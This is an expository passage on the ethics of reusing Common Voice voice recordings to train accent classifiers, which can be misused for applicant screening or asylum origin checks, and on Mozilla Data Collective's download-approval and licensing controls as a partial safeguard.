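People may agree to help software recognize speech in their accent without wanting it to infer where they come from. Common Voice's stated purpose is mainly to train and test transcription systems. *Vox-Profile* (2025), a benchmark for classifying speakers' traits, reused Common Voice recordings to train accent classifiers. Researchers need such classifiers to find gaps in other systems, but an employer could use one to screen job applicants. The same kind of data could improve DIAS, the German software for checking asylum seekers' origins.

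One reply is that withholding data doesn't stop profiling. Germany introduced DIAS despite its limited coverage, and more Sudanese recordings could protect truthful Sudanese applicants from being wrongly contradicted. But a more accurate tool is also easier to justify using on more people. Developers also can't solve the problem by removing accents from the recordings. Lin and colleagues explain that speech combines words, identity and accent in a single signal, so removing one often damages the others. Any protection has to come from rules about who may use the recordings and for what.

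Mozilla Data Collective, a platform that grew out of Common Voice, gives some of this control to the groups that supply the data. By May 2026 it had over 600 datasets from more than 190 organisations. That month, Mozilla Foundation (2026) announced that uploaders could require approval for each download. A language association could let a university study its recordings but refuse a company that sells screening software. A planned feature would also let uploaders set a price and keep the whole licence fee, which would partly answer the objection that speakers are paid once while others profit.

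But whoever uploads the data controls it, and an association may not share the money with the speakers or agree with them about acceptable uses. High prices could also keep out independent researchers who check whether commercial systems work for the community. Even with an approval process, a community can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so one worried about profiling needs to agree on its terms before the first release.
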